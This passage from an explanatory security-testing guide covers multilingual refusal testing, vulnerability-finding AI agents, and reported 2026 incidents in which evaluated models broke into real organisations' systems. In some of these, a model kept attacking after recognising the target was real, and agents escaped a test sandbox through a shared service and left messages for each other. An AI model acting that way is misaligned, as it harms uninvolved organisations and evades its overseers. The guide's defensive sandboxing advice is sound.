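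Testing also needs human judgement about language and culture. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the refusals they had learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. That is encouraging for a shop with Dutch customers, but less common languages may give different results. A remark harmless in one country can also be offensive in another. People also have to choose which impacts matter and notice when two minor findings belong together.

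### AI systems that find software flaws

The web tester might also give the shop's source code to an AI agent and ask it to look for vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews what such agents had achieved on real software by November 2026, grading each task by how much of the work a person still had to do and what share of the results were correct. By October 2025, agents given a target could find vulnerabilities, prove them with a working demonstration and write fixes, all without human help.

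The best agents now produce few false alarms. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic offered only to selected partners. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to anyone. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, 94.5% of the reports on one company's code proved true. But quality varies widely between sources. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid. The shop should have someone confirm each finding before changing its code.

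These percentages measure how often a reported flaw is real, not how many flaws the agent missed, which nobody knows for real software. An agent might well flag the approval address in the shop's code, but the review covers ordinary software flaws, not how well agents predict the behaviour of a model inside an application. An empty report would therefore be weak evidence that the refund chain doesn't exist.

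Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same period of 2025. AI systems may have caused much of this increase, but only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter name one as the finder, and most records name no tool at all. So far, neither repairs nor attacks have become noticeably faster. In a sample of reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

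Finding flaws may therefore no longer be the main limit on defenders. Outside developers made fixes for only 5% to 26% of the reports that programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of carefully selected reports. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of flaw involved, but it supports Lbath and colleagues' advice that companies run such agents on their own code, where they can also fix the flaws. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. AI agents did much of the reading for it, although two of its authors checked every step of the resulting map of abilities.

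### Securing the test itself

An agent that can find and exploit flaws may attack systems outside the test, as happened several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed them.

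The models had to break into a fictional company's network to find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. One fictional company also shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

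Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about their surroundings. That explains much of what happened, but in all four runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. Testers therefore can't count on the model to notice a mistake in the setup and stop.

The incident at OpenAI was larger. During a cybersecurity test in July, its agents broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, the public collection of models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test machines had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Agents that should have worked alone could leave messages for one another on the same service.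 Because the test was meant to measure what the models could do, they ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe.

An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. The intrusion at Hugging Face began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

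Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, so their work is a useful check on what the agents did that week, but the account of the missed signs in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. Lbath and colleagues mention similar events involving Meta's models in a sentence that doesn't describe what went wrong.

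Several rules follow for anyone who lets an agent attack a test system:

- Block all outgoing connections except those on an agreed list, and try to get past the block before the agent starts. Anthropic thinks that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped.
- Treat each shared service, including one for installing software, as a possible way out. A test run should have its own copy of the service or none.
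- Give the agent an accurate list of permitted targets, and check that no fictional company has the name of a real one. Anthropic believes that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept its models off the internet.
- Watch the actions as they happen, with someone ready to stop the run. After an unexplained event, the run should not resume until the people in charge understand it.
- Limit the time and effort spent on each task, and let the agent report that it is stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages during the incident.
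- Hold outside suppliers to the same rules.

The shop's own test is much less dangerous, but a copied website often contains the real site's passwords. If the developers forgot to replace the payment service key, a successful attack on the copy would send out real money. The team should therefore check before the first message that every key in the copy is fake or opens only a test account. The exception is the key to the model server, which has to be real, so the team gives the copy a separate one with a spending limit and cancels it when the test ends.
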